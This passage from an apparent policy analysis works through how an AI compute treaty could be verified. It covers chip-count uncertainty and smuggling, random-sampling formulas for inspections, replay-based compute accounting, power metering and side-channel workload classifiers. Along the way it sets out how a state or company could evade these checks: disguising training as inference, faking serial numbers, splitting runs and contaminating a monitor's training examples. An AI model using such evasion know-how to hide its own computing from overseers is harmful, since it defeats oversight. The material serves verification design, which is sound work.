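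A treaty might still count chips smuggled into China. Selling them is legal there, so the government could declare them, and they are already in the world total because Nvidia booked them as sales. But they show that a chip can leave the factory with a complete record and still disappear from the seller's accounts a few months later. A treaty would have advantages over export controls, especially China's cooperation, but it could not assume that tracking chips as they leave the factory is enough to establish where they end up.

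### Chips outside the count

Epoch AI thinks that chipmakers it does not track, including Meta, Microsoft and Intel, account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, though it describes its research on some of them as shallow. If their share were exactly 10%, the world total would be 22.4 million H100-equivalents instead of 20.2 million.

Older chips add less computing power. The data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most other makers. Nvidia began shipping the A100 in 2020, so early units are missing, but each has only about a third of an H100's computing power. Matching 10,000 H100s would require collecting more than 30,000 A100s and keeping them running.

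Consumer chips are harder to dismiss. Epoch AI leaves out gaming processors, as do Koopmanschap and Barten. Nearly 90% of Nvidia's recent revenue comes from data center products, which suggests that the omission is small, but gaming chips are cheap for the computing power they offer, so their share of revenue understates their share of computing power. They are usually spread across millions of homes and offices and are poorly suited to large AI workloads. Better methods for training over slow connections would make them more useful for this work, and a registry of data center chips would not include them.

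Domestic production in China could become the largest gap in the count, because it can bypass both TSMC and foreign customs offices. Epoch AI's best estimate is that Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, while the US Commerce Department put the figure at 200,000. The lower figure may cover only chips from a fully Chinese supply chain, since Huawei had also relied on imported processor dies and memory. Cambricon, a smaller designer whose chips come from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025 and reportedly aimed for 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today. The known Chinese factories would still need inspectors on site. Without them, the count would again rest on outside estimates, which can differ by a factor of four.

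### What an uncertain total does to a share

Suppose inspectors have verified 98.5% of an estimated world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The remaining 1.5% is about 303,000 H100-equivalents, enough for thirty clusters of 10,000. If the true total is larger than the estimate by a fraction *e*, the inspectors have still verified only 19.9 million, so every additional chip is unverified and the real coverage is 98.5% divided by 1 + *e*.

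| True total | Real coverage | Unverified H100-equivalents | Clusters of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.2 million (as estimated) | 98.5% | 303,000 | 30 |
| 2% higher | 96.6% | 707,000 | 71 |
| 5% higher | 93.8% | 1.3 million | 131 |
| 10% higher | 89.5% | 2.3 million | 232 |

Underestimating the total number of chips by 5% lowers the coverage share by less than five percentage points, but it more than quadruples the number of chips that could be unverified. If the verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that its total is more than 5% too low, the highest share it can claim with 95% confidence is 93.8%, however carefully it inspected the chips it knew about. To be sure that fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents are unverified, it would have to know the total to within about 0.05%.

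For a single country the problem can be much worse. Suppose that at the end of 2025 China declares only the 1.12 million H100-equivalents from official Nvidia sales and Huawei, and inspectors verify every one. The smuggling estimate then gives the following results.

| Smuggled compute (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Share verified |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.41 million | 79% |
| 660,000 | 1.78 million | 63% |
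| 1.6 million | 2.72 million | 41% |

A fuller declaration would help, but the verifier would have trouble telling whether it was complete. If China declared 1.78 million chips, the figure would match the median estimate, but 940,000 could be missing if the true total were at the top of the interval. At the median total, 98.5% coverage would leave at most about 27,000 chips missing. The interval for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million wide, almost fifty times that allowance. Inspectors would need the sellers' shipment records, access to Chinese factories and a way to follow chips through resellers before anyone could defend a claim of 98.5% coverage for China.

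A fixed percentage also covers more chips as the total stock grows. About 10 million H100-equivalents were sold in 2025. If sales were 2.5 times as high in 2026, the world total would reach roughly 45 million by the end of that year. An unverified 1.5% would then be about 675,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 67 clusters of 10,000 instead of 30.

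## Inspecting a random sample of declared chips

A verifier with a list of a million declared chips can inspect a few hundred chosen at random. If thousands of chips on the list are missing or misused, the inspectors will very probably find at least one of them. This method is inexpensive, and errors in the estimated world total do not affect the result, but it covers only chips on the list.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes three tasks for an inspector to carry out on each chip. The inspector first checks that the serial number matches the one drawn from the list, which shows that the prover still has the chip, then reads the firmware's log of the chip's activity, and finally looks for signs that somebody has tampered with the logging. The inspector can travel to the data center, or the prover can send the server to a neutral site, which may suit a state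 that does not want foreign inspectors inside its buildings.

### The basic formula

Suppose a list contains *N* chips and *M* of them are in violation, whether missing, misused or altered. A chip drawn at random is in order with probability 1 − *M*/*N*. If the inspectors draw *n* times, the chance that every chip they see is in order is that probability multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

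$$P = 1-\left(1-\frac{M}{N}\right)^{n}$$

and the number of inspections needed for a chosen detection probability is

$$n = \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-M/N)}$$

rounded up. If 10,000 chips out of 1 million are in violation, the bad share is 1%, and a 90% chance of detection takes log(0.1)/log(0.99) = 229.1, so 230 inspections. In a list of 20 million, roughly the world's stock at the end of 2025, the same 10,000 chips are only 0.05% of the total. Finding one of them then takes about 4,600 inspections.

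| Detection probability | 10,000 bad chips in 1 million | 10,000 bad chips in 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 230 | 4,605 |
| 95% | 299 | 5,990 |
| 99% | 459 | 9,209 |

When bad chips are a small share of the list, the sample needed for a 90% chance of detection is close to 2.3 × *N*/*M*. Inspectors therefore have to check about 2.3/*M* of the list, however long it is, or 0.023% if there are 10,000 bad chips. Raising the detection probability from 90% to 99% only doubles the number of inspections, but catching a violation one tenth the size takes ten times as many. The workload depends mostly on how small a violation the treaty counts as significant.

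The formula allows inspectors to draw the same chip twice, which in practice they would avoid. Without repeats, the exact probability is

$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{N-M}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} = 1-\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{N-M-i}{N-i}$$

Each good chip inspectors set aside slightly raises the share of bad chips among the rest, so the exact probability of finding a bad chip is a little higher than the simple formula gives. With 10,000 bad chips in 1 million, the answer is still 230 inspections, but the difference matters for short lists. For 10 bad chips in 1,000, the exact formula gives 205 inspections and the simple one 230. For a single bad chip in 1,000, the exact formula gives 900 and the simple one 2,302, which is more chips than the list contains. The simple formula never gives too few inspections, so planners can use it safely.

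### Shavit's formula for training runs

A treaty that limits training would probably set its threshold in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a run, so a verifier has to work out how many chips a forbidden run would involve. The verifier also needs evidence of what each chip was doing. Shavit proposes that firmware save a fingerprint of the chip's memory at random moments. During training, the memory holds part of the model's weights (the numbers it learns), and an inspector can later ask the prover to show which training run produced those weights. Inspecting a chip that took part in a forbidden run can reveal the run only if the chip saved a fingerprint during it.

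Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period. It is easier to read with two of its parts, *u* and *w*, written separately:

$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T}\cdot\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-uw)},\qquad u=\frac{H}{aTC},\qquad w=1-e^{-fT_m}$$

The other letters are Shavit's and differ from those in the earlier formula for credence:

- *s* is the number of chips inspected per monitoring period.
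- *p* is the detection probability that the verifier wants.
- *H* is the size of the training run to catch, in FLOP.
- *a* is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform per day.
- *T* is the length of the run in days.
- *C* is the number of chips that the prover owns.
- *f* is the average number of snapshots that a chip saves per day.
- *T*<sub>m</sub> is the length of a monitoring period in days, and also the time within which the verifier wants to catch a run after it ends.

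The run needs *H*/*a* days of work by a single chip, or *H*/(*aT*) chips working for *T* days. Dividing that number of chips by *C* gives *u*, the share of the prover's chips involved (*M*/*N* in the basic formula). Snapshots come at random times, and *w* is the chance that a chip saves at least one in a monitoring period. Multiplying *u* by *w* gives the chance that one inspected chip reveals the run. The factor *T*<sub>m</sub>/*T* in front spreads the inspections over the length of the run.

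Shavit's table of sample sizes includes a training run the size of PaLM's, by a prover with 100,000 H100s. PaLM, a language model that Google published in 2022, took 2.56 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The calculation assumes that an H100 performs up to 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> per day, so the run takes about 29,630 chip-days. Spread over 365 days, it occupies 81.2 chips, or 0.0812% of the prover's stock. With 0.1 snapshots per day and a monitoring period of 30 days, 95% of the participating chips hold a snapshot, so inspecting one chip reveals the run with probability 0.0771%. To detect the run with probability *p* = 0.9, inspectors must check log(0.1)/log(1 − 0.000771), or about 2,984, chips over the year, which Shavit's table rounds to 2,980. That is 245.3 chips per monitoring period. Rounding up to 246 brings the total to about 2,990 a year.

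The 90% chance of detection is cumulative over a full year of inspections, so after six months the prover still has about a one in three chance of having gone undetected.

The same table shows how quickly the burden falls as the forbidden run gets larger. The last two rows below are projections for models with 280 billion and 1 trillion weights.

| Run to catch | Training FLOP | H100s needed for one year | Samples per year, 100,000 chips | Samples per year, 10 million chips |
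|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

Inspectors would have to check about a quarter of all chips every year to catch runs the size of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They would need to check fewer than one in a thousand to catch the largest run in the table.

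Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2*H*, because a snapshot from the first *H* FLOP of a run does not prove a violation. The prover could have stopped before reaching the limit. A verifier that wants the 90% to apply to runs of PaLM's size therefore has to put half that size into the formula, which roughly doubles the sample to 5,970 a year. However, Shavit also assumes that the prover uses every chip at full speed. Real training runs use chips less efficiently, so they need more of them and are easier to find.

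Using fewer chips for longer does little to help a prover avoid detection, because each chip goes through more rounds of inspection. The length of the run therefore barely affects how many chips must be inspected each year. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to as much as 100 times its length lowers the detection probability by less than 5%. Spreading the run over more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either, since the total number of snapshots stays the same and more chips hold them.

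Shavit also estimates the worldwide inspection burden. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need roughly 232,000 samples a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within 30 days of its end. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had for nuclear sites in 2021.

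The world may soon have the stock of chips that Shavit imagined, equivalent to 30 million H100s. If sales grow 2.5-fold this year, there will be about 45 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. The formula then gives about 340,000 samples a year for a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and about 3,400 for a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Sampling remains practical as the stock grows, provided that the limit rises with it. If better algorithms make small runs dangerous, the limit has to fall instead, and a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many samples.

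### Baker's variant and later designs

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, uses a simpler version of the formula:

$$n = F\cdot\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-M/N)}$$

Here *F* is the number of inspection rounds per year, and the other symbols are defined as before. The formula starts from a number of chips instead of a number of FLOP, and it leaves out snapshots because a chip that works on a run for a year will almost certainly save one. Baker assumes that a serious violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year and that the world has 2.5 billion chips. With one round a year, a 90% chance of detection then requires 580,000 inspections for the smallest such violation and 58,000 for the largest.

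Baker calls these calculations back-of-the-envelope and deliberately chose a high figure of 2.5 billion, more than 100 times the number of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. With 20.2 million chips, the same formula gives about 4,650 inspections for a violation of 10,000 chips.

A third estimate from the same year concerned smuggling. In *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*, Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023) proposed that sellers register each controlled chip with the US Commerce Department, and that officials check whether the registered owners of a random sample still have them. They estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would cost less than $5 million and give more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling chips on the scale of a supercomputer, meaning thousands of chips. That confidence level is consistent with the basic formula, which gives a 90% chance of detection with 5,000 inspections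 when about 0.046% of the chips are missing, or 4,600 out of 10 million.

These early calculations showed that the number of inspections need not rule out a treaty, but they were not designs that a government could adopt. Later work gives sampling a smaller role. Baker and colleagues (2025) keep random checks of where chips are and who owns them, using identifiers that are hard to fake, but they no longer rely on chip logs alone to establish what the chips computed. Logging needs security features that many chips lack, and a state with physical access to a chip may be able to defeat them. As an alternative, they propose network taps and sensors, some of which engineers could add to existing data centers. The verifier would then check that the declared work accounts for all the computing that a data center could have done.

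*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a regime that tries to locate every cluster of chips above a trivial size and monitors how the prover uses each one. In such a regime, random inspections test whether the inventory is accurate, and continuous monitoring is the main way to catch forbidden training.

### What a clean sample supports

If all the inspected chips pass, the verifier can turn the formula around and ask how large the bad share could be. For a confidence level of 1 − *α*, the upper bound *q* on the share satisfies (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> = *α*, which gives

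$$q = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

With 199 clean chips and *α* = 0.05, *q* is 1.494%, so the verifier can say with 95% confidence that at most 1.5% of the chips on the list are bad. With 198 clean chips the bound would be 1.502%, so 199 is the smallest sample that supports this claim. The 95% bound for *n* clean chips is about 3/*n*.

In a list of 1 million, that bound still allows 15,000 bad chips. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 10,000 chips in 20 million are bad, the inspectors would need to check 5,990 randomly chosen chips and find none bad.

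If one of the 199 chips fails, the 95% bound rises from 1.5% to about 2.4%. To keep it at 1.5% with one failure, the inspectors would have needed to check 315 chips. This matters mainly for innocent errors, such as a mistyped serial number. If the failed chip shows deliberate tampering, the verifier has found a violation and the bound hardly matters.

The 95% is still not the probability that the prover complies. The two are nearly equal for a verifier who initially considered every share of bad chips from 0% to 100% equally likely, because after inspecting 199 chips and finding none bad, that verifier would assign a 95.1% probability to the share being at most 1.5%. Few governments would start with that assumption, since it means expecting about half of the prover's chips to be bad.

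An example from arms control in space shows the difference between reassuring the verifier and deterring the prover. In *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, Huber (2026) considers inspecting a random tenth of a large satellite constellation for hidden nuclear warheads, with a 90% chance of recognising a warhead on an inspected satellite. If the inspectors find nothing, they can be 43.3% confident that there are at most five warheads, assuming that every possible number was equally likely beforehand. A state that hid five warheads would have faced a 37.6% chance of discovery. Huber suggests that this risk may be enough to deter a violator, even though the assurance seems weak.

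Neither figure covers items missing from the list. In the earlier example of a state with 1,000,000 declared and 200,000 undeclared chips, a clean sample of 199 allows for up to 15,000 bad chips among the declared ones. Adding the undeclared chips gives 215,000 out of 1.2 million, or about 18% of the state's chips. Further inspections from the same list can't bring that below 16.7%, because the undeclared chips alone make up that share.

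### Missing chips

A violator with both listed and unlisted chips would prefer to cheat with the unlisted ones. Suppose a forbidden run needs 10,000 chips and the violator takes 8,000 of them from an unlisted stock. Only 2,000 of the 1 million listed chips are then in violation, so 230 random inspections have a 37% chance of finding at least one, compared with 90% if all 10,000 were listed. If all 10,000 are unlisted, the chance is zero.

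Shavit proposes a directory of chip owners that starts at the factory. Each company that handles the chips is responsible for any that go missing while it has them, and owners report resales and damaged chips. The random inspections also test the directory by checking whether the registered owner still has the chip. But a directory built today from sales records would have large gaps because of the smuggling Epoch AI has estimated.

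Inspectors can find some of the missing entries by checking chips in the server room against the list. Baker proposes that they count the chips in a room and look up the identifiers of a random selection. If 1% of the chips in a large data center are unlisted, 230 random lookups have a 90% chance of finding at least one. Baker also proposes that inspectors compare buildings with their declared plans, since a prover could keep chips in a concealed room. These checks need a known building, so finding hidden data centers requires other methods.

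The parties may also agree to leave some chips off the list. Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and therefore expected some chips to be exempt from logging. The guarantee then applies only to the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor. A percentage that leaves exempt chips out of its total would overstate the verifier's coverage.

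### Choosing at random

The formula is valid only if every chip on the list has the same chance of inspection and the prover cannot predict the draw. The same requirement applies in *SciCheck* (2026), which uses the formula on recorded segments of training runs. In a treaty between rivals, neither side should control the draw. Each side could commit to a secret number in advance, and a public rule could combine the two numbers once both sides have revealed them.

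Because of travel costs, it is cheaper to inspect many chips in one building than one chip in each of many buildings, but doing so can make detection much less likely. Suppose 1 million chips are spread evenly over 1,000 sites, and the 10,000 bad ones fill ten of those sites. If inspectors draw 230 chips at random from the whole list, they have a 90% chance of finding a bad one, but they have to visit about 205 sites. If they instead choose 23 sites at random and check ten chips at each, the chance falls to about 21%. The chips at each site are either all good or all bad, so checking more than one there adds little information. A claim about the number of inspected chips should therefore also include the number of sites they came from.

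Some schemes deliberately sample sites rather than individual chips. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, at about $2.5 million a year. If each of those 420 inspections covered only one chip, a given chip would have a 0.04% chance of being inspected, so each inspection has to cover a whole site. The auditors would count the servers, examine a few closely, and visit large sites more often. This is an efficient way to detect the diversion of a typical chip, which is probably at a large site. But a smuggler can choose a small site that auditors seldom visit, where the chance of detection may be well below 95%.

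Inspectors also shouldn't give every chip an equal chance of selection if some chips are much more powerful than others. The earlier list has 900,000 chips equal to one H100 each and 100,000 equal to four each. A violator who needs the computing power of 10,000 H100s can use 2,500 of the powerful chips, which are only 0.25% of the list. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would need 920 inspections if every chip had an equal chance of selection, but only 299 if each chip's chance were proportional to its power.

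### Moving chips before an inspection

In the worked example, a sample of 230 chips contains 2.3 bad ones on average. To pass the inspection, the prover only needs to deal with the two or three bad chips in the sample, not all 10,000. If it learns the serial numbers a week in advance, it may be able to bring those chips back from a secret site.

Baker suggests randomly timed inspections at short notice, with inspectors watching the exits so that nobody can carry chips from an unchecked room to a checked one. A prover could also claim that it had just shipped out the chip the inspectors asked for, so data centers and warehouses would have to keep each chip for a minimum period before passing it on. Huber's plan for satellites similarly requires a satellite to hold its orbit for a period before each inspection.

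Shavit's logs add some protection, because a chip brought back from a secret site would still carry its snapshots, but only if the prover cannot erase the log or disable it without leaving marks. For chips without logs, the detection probability depends partly on the time between announcing the draw and seeing the chip, so a confidence claim that omits this time is incomplete.

### Violations that inspectors miss

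So far the inspectors have recognised every bad chip they saw. If they recognise one only with probability *κ*, the formula becomes

$$P = 1-\left(1-\kappa\frac{M}{N}\right)^{n}$$

If inspectors recognize a bad chip only 50% of the time, the sample needed for a 90% chance of finding a violation roughly doubles. For 10,000 bad chips in 1 million, it rises from 230 to 460, and for 10,000 in 20 million, from 4,605 to 9,210. If inspectors still check only 230 chips in the first case, their chance of finding a violation falls to 68%. Huber's exact formula for sampling without repeats, in which *D* of *N* satellites carry warheads and inspectors check *M* of them, behaves the same way. As long as the sample is a small part of the whole, the recognition probability and the sampled fraction affect the chance of detection only through their product.

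Shavit's equation already includes a recognition probability, the 95% chance that a participating chip has saved a snapshot. If chips saved one snapshot every 100 days instead of every 10, only 26% would have one after a month, and the PaLM example would take about 10,900 samples a year. More frequent snapshots reduce the number of inspections needed but interrupt training more often.

Larger samples make up for missed violations only if the misses are independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the prover has found a way to alter chips that the inspectors' test cannot detect. Then 230 inspections give a detection probability of 45%, and even inspecting every chip gives only 50%. The average chance of recognizing an altered chip is 50% in this example too, but doubling the sample barely helps. This seriously weakens any figure for state adversaries, because they would test their alterations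 against the known inspection method before using them. Running different kinds of test on the same chips would help more than inspecting more chips.

Inspectors can also report violations that are not there. Huber allows one false alarm per 1,000 inspections and follows every alarm with a closer second inspection. At that rate, 230 inspections of a fully compliant list would produce at least one false alarm 21% of the time, and 4,605 inspections would do so 99% of the time. A chip treaty with samples of these sizes would need a second check before anyone made an accusation.

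### Fake serial numbers

A serial number on a label is weak evidence that the right chip is inside the server. In March 2026, the US Department of Justice alleged that smugglers had set up thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive a manufacturer's inspectors after sending the real ones to China. According to the indictment, as described in The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, the smugglers used heat guns to swap labels and serial numbers, and a US Commerce Department inspector also saw replicas. Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that one defendant has since pleaded guilty and that the manufacturer's co-founder denies the charges.

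With replicas this convincing, inspectors would recognise almost none of them, and the size of the sample would hardly matter. Switching on the server would have exposed a non-working copy, but a better replica might contain a cheap working chip that reports a false number. The inspector therefore needs a test that only the genuine chip can pass. A chip could hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to answer a fresh challenge from the inspector. Shavit warns that attackers may be able to extract such keys by measuring a chip's physical behaviour, so inspectors would still need to examine the chips physically.

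Remote checks are cheaper but depend even more on authenticity. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that video inspections are easier to fake than visits, and that AI can generate a false video feed. It also describes measuring how long a chip takes to reply to trusted servers at known locations, which limits how far the chip can be from those servers. This method locates whatever device holds the key, so it cannot replace checking that the key is still in the right chip.

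### Several provers sharing one run

The number of bad chips in a list depends on whose chips it covers. Suppose 20 provers each own 1 million chips and contribute 500 to a forbidden run on 10,000 chips. A verifier that inspects 230 chips from one prover has an 11% chance of finding one used in the run, because only 0.05% of that prover's chips are involved. If it inspects 230 chips from each of the 20 provers, or 4,600 in total, the detection probability is again 90%.

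Shavit therefore recommends treating all provers as one large prover if they might cooperate. This is a particular concern in an international treaty, because a government could order several companies to pool their chips. The approach works only if the verifier can inspect every prover. If half the provers are outside the agreement, they can host the entire training run, and inspections of the other half will never find it.

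*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a developer might also avoid detection by splitting a large training run into many small ones. Each piece could stay below the FLOP limit, and an inspector who found a snapshot would trace it to a run that looked legal. The paper proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce, so that a developer cannot secretly continue from an earlier model. Without a rule like this, inspectors could sample a participating chip, recognise it as genuine, read its log correctly and still record no violation.

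## Checking what declared chips were used for

An inspector who has found a chip and confirmed its identity still doesn't know whether it was used to, say, answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model. The main proposal for finding out is compute accounting. As Baker and colleagues define it, a verifier establishes how much computing a prover did and checks that declared uses explain a high fraction of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the aim as ensuring that, once the verifier has confirmed the declared work, too few chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) remain for a violation.

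A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If confirmed work used 6.84 million of them, the verifier has accounted for 95% of the total. The other 360,000 chip-hours equal 500 chips running all month. To calculate this percentage, the verifier needs to know that the records are true, how many chip-hours each recorded job took, and how much computing the site did in total. The truth of the records is the easiest of the three to check.

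### Recording and replaying work

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a detailed design for rival states, in a working draft that invites corrections. It works roughly as follows:

1. Network taps copy the data that enters and leaves the prover's servers.
2. The taps compute a hash of each slice of data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal its contents. The verifier receives only signed hashes.
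3. The prover keeps the data itself and describes which job each slice belongs to.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the prover has to bring the matching data into an isolated room at the site.
5. Computers in that room run the job again and report only what the parties agreed to disclose, such as whether the result matched and whether the rules allowed the job.

The prover commits to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will choose, so it can't change a false record afterwards. Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because each can bring its own computers and compare the results. The hashes are useful only if the taps, the isolated room and the guards watching them are already in place.

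The arithmetic is the same as for inspecting chips. Suppose the prover has recorded 1 million units of work, 500 of them false, and the verifier replays each unit with a probability of 1%. The chance that it replays at least one false unit is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{500} = 99.3\%$$

With 100 false units the chance would be 63%.

A large violation would leave so many false records that the verifier could replay far less than 1% of all records and still be likely to find a false one. Using 5,000 chips for 90 days takes 10.8 million chip-hours. If each record covers one chip-hour and the prover disguises the whole violation as permitted work, replaying one record in 4.7 million, chosen at random, gives a 90% chance of finding a false one. Replaying one in a million raises the chance to more than 99.99%.

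This matters because replay can take a lot of compute. The verifier needs hardware that it trusts, but an exact replay may depend on the prover's type of chip, which could contain a hidden flaw. Software that imitates the chip avoids this problem, but one expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that it would use around 10,000 times as much compute as the original computation. Even then, replaying one record in a million would take only about 1% as much compute as the work being checked.

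### What a successful replay leaves open

A replay shows that the recorded program, given the recorded inputs, produces the recorded result. Baker and colleagues call this property faithfulness. They distinguish it from uniqueness, which means that nobody could in practice have produced the record without doing the recorded work. A faithful record may not be unique, because a prover might be able to reach the same result with less work. For training, the proposed defences include starting weights and a data order that the verifier can confirm are random, and tests for memorisation of the most recent training data. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and a random data order doesn't suit training in which the model generates its own data as it goes.

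Replay also can't find work that nobody recorded. If the prover records 6 million of its 7.2 million chip-hours, and every record is true, the verifier can replay all of them without finding a fault. The other 1.2 million chip-hours could have been idle or spent on a forbidden training run. Network taps make omissions harder because the prover doesn't choose what they copy, but they don't record a computation whose data never crosses a tapped cable. The 99.3% detection probability therefore applies only to false records. To learn about missing ones, the verifier has to compare the records with what the chips could have done.

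### Converting records into chip-hours

One method assumes that the prover ran its declared work efficiently. The verifier counts the operations in the declared work and divides by the number that a chip can usefully perform in an hour:

$$\text{chip-hours accounted for} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour}\times\text{utilisation}}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful operations. Baker and colleagues report values from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Around 50% is common in large training runs.

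The utilisation that the verifier assumes can matter more than everything the replays establish. Suppose the site with 10,000 chips declares a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, on chips with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the run takes 6.94 million chip-hours, or 96% of the month's capacity. At 50%, it takes 5.56 million, or 77%. If the verifier assumes 40% and the prover secretly achieves 50%, the prover gains 1.39 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 1,900 chips running all month. If the verifier assumes 50% and an honest prover manages only 40%, 23% of the capacity appears to be missing.

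Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on the best utilisation achievable in practice and giving the prover technical help to reach it. This would reduce false alarms. However, a state might not want its rival's engineers to tune its software, and the help would transfer technology to the prover.

**Duplicated operations** cause a similar problem. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. If a run needs 10<sup>25</sup> distinct operations and the chips repeat a third of them, they perform 1.33 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A verifier that estimates the total from physical measurements but counts only distinct operations as explained will find a quarter of the work unexplained. If it always allows for the repeats, a prover that avoids them can use that many operations for something else. Banning repeats would remove the ambiguity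 but make training considerably less efficient. Inference (running a finished model to produce answers) normally involves no such repeats, so a verifier can account for its operations more precisely.

A dishonest prover could also overstate how much computing its declared work used, for instance by declaring work it never performed or work that needed less computing than it claimed. The verifier can look for near-identical jobs and require matching intermediate results as well as final ones. Baker and colleagues think detecting declared but useless calculations would be the most difficult part, because the verifier would have to judge whether a program needs all its operations.

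**Idle time** is harmless in most data centers, since demand for AI services rises and falls. But if a site's records show that its chips were busy for 60% of the month, the verifier needs evidence that they were off or waiting for the other 40%. That evidence has to come from outside the records, which can't rule out unrecorded work.

### Measuring power

Electricity meters are attractive because every operation uses energy and the verifier can install them on the power supply without relying on the prover's chips. Baker and colleagues propose to estimate total operations by multiplying the measured power by the number of operations per unit of energy and adding up the result over time. But this efficiency varies with the number format, the data, the voltage and how far the data travels within the chip, all of which the prover controls.

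Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing a power meter would fail to exclude. They express it as a fraction *β* of the operations that the machine could perform in the declared number format. Two limits apply, and *β* is the smaller one:

$$\beta = \min\left\{\,h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}}-r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}}+\frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hidden}}\,C_{\max}},\;\; \gamma(1-h)\right\}$$

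- *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses.
- *r*<sub>high</sub> and *r*<sub>low</sub> are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation.
- *r*<sub>hidden</sub> is the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation.
- Δ*E*<sub>0</sub> is the uncertainty about energy used for other purposes, such as cooling and idling.
- *C*<sub>max</sub> is the number of operations that the machine could perform in the declared format.
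- *γ* is the peak speed of the hidden work's number format divided by that of the declared one.

Energy and time both limit how much hidden work a prover can run. The verifier has to allow for an honest prover whose declared work uses a lot of energy, so a prover that does the same work with less energy can use the difference for hidden work. For example, if declared work fills half the machine and uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy per operation, and hidden work uses 0.5, the 0.4-unit difference alone leaves enough energy for hidden work to fill 0.5 × 0.4/0.5, or 40%, of capacity. Hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

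Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a worst-case *β* of 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the A100's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit integer operations as for 16-bit ones, so hidden 8-bit work could match the machine's full 16-bit capacity in half the time. The worst case assumes all the conditions that most favour a cheat, and these may not be possible together. But Kimpson and colleagues also found a schedule that used the same energy as honest work and gave a *β* of at least 0.41. With the tightest restrictions, including replay of the declared work under observed operating conditions, *β* fell to 0.059.

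At a site with 10,000 chips, these values correspond to the capacity of 4,100 chips for the matching schedule and 590 for the most restricted case. The calculation assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place, which the meter can't establish by itself. Power measurement and replay therefore depend on each other, but they can still fail for different reasons.

### Recognising work from outside

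A verifier could instead check whether the chips' physical behavior matches the declared work. Training alternates between calculating errors and updating the model, which leaves a pattern in power use and other physical signals. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports that a classifier detected 94–100% of undisguised training in tests on seventeen models. It also reports how much several methods of disguising training slowed it down. For a treaty, the detection rate for disguised training and the slowdown from disguising it matter more than the detection rate for undisguised training.

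*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) included 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as inference or work unrelated to AI. However, its signals come from the monitored machine, and Kimpson and colleagues point out that such readings pass through hardware the prover controls. They also report that existing classifiers of this kind lose accuracy when the work is disguised.

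These monitors can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes one that learns the electrical pattern of declared work and raises an alarm when the current deviates from it. If the examples it learns from include hidden training, it learns to treat training as normal. With clean examples, the monitor flagged 0.6% of declared work, measured on the same data it had learned from. This false alarm rate fell as training contaminated the examples, which would look like an improvement. The study proposes periodically giving the monitor work known to be training and checking that it still raises an alarm.

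### Measuring traffic and memory

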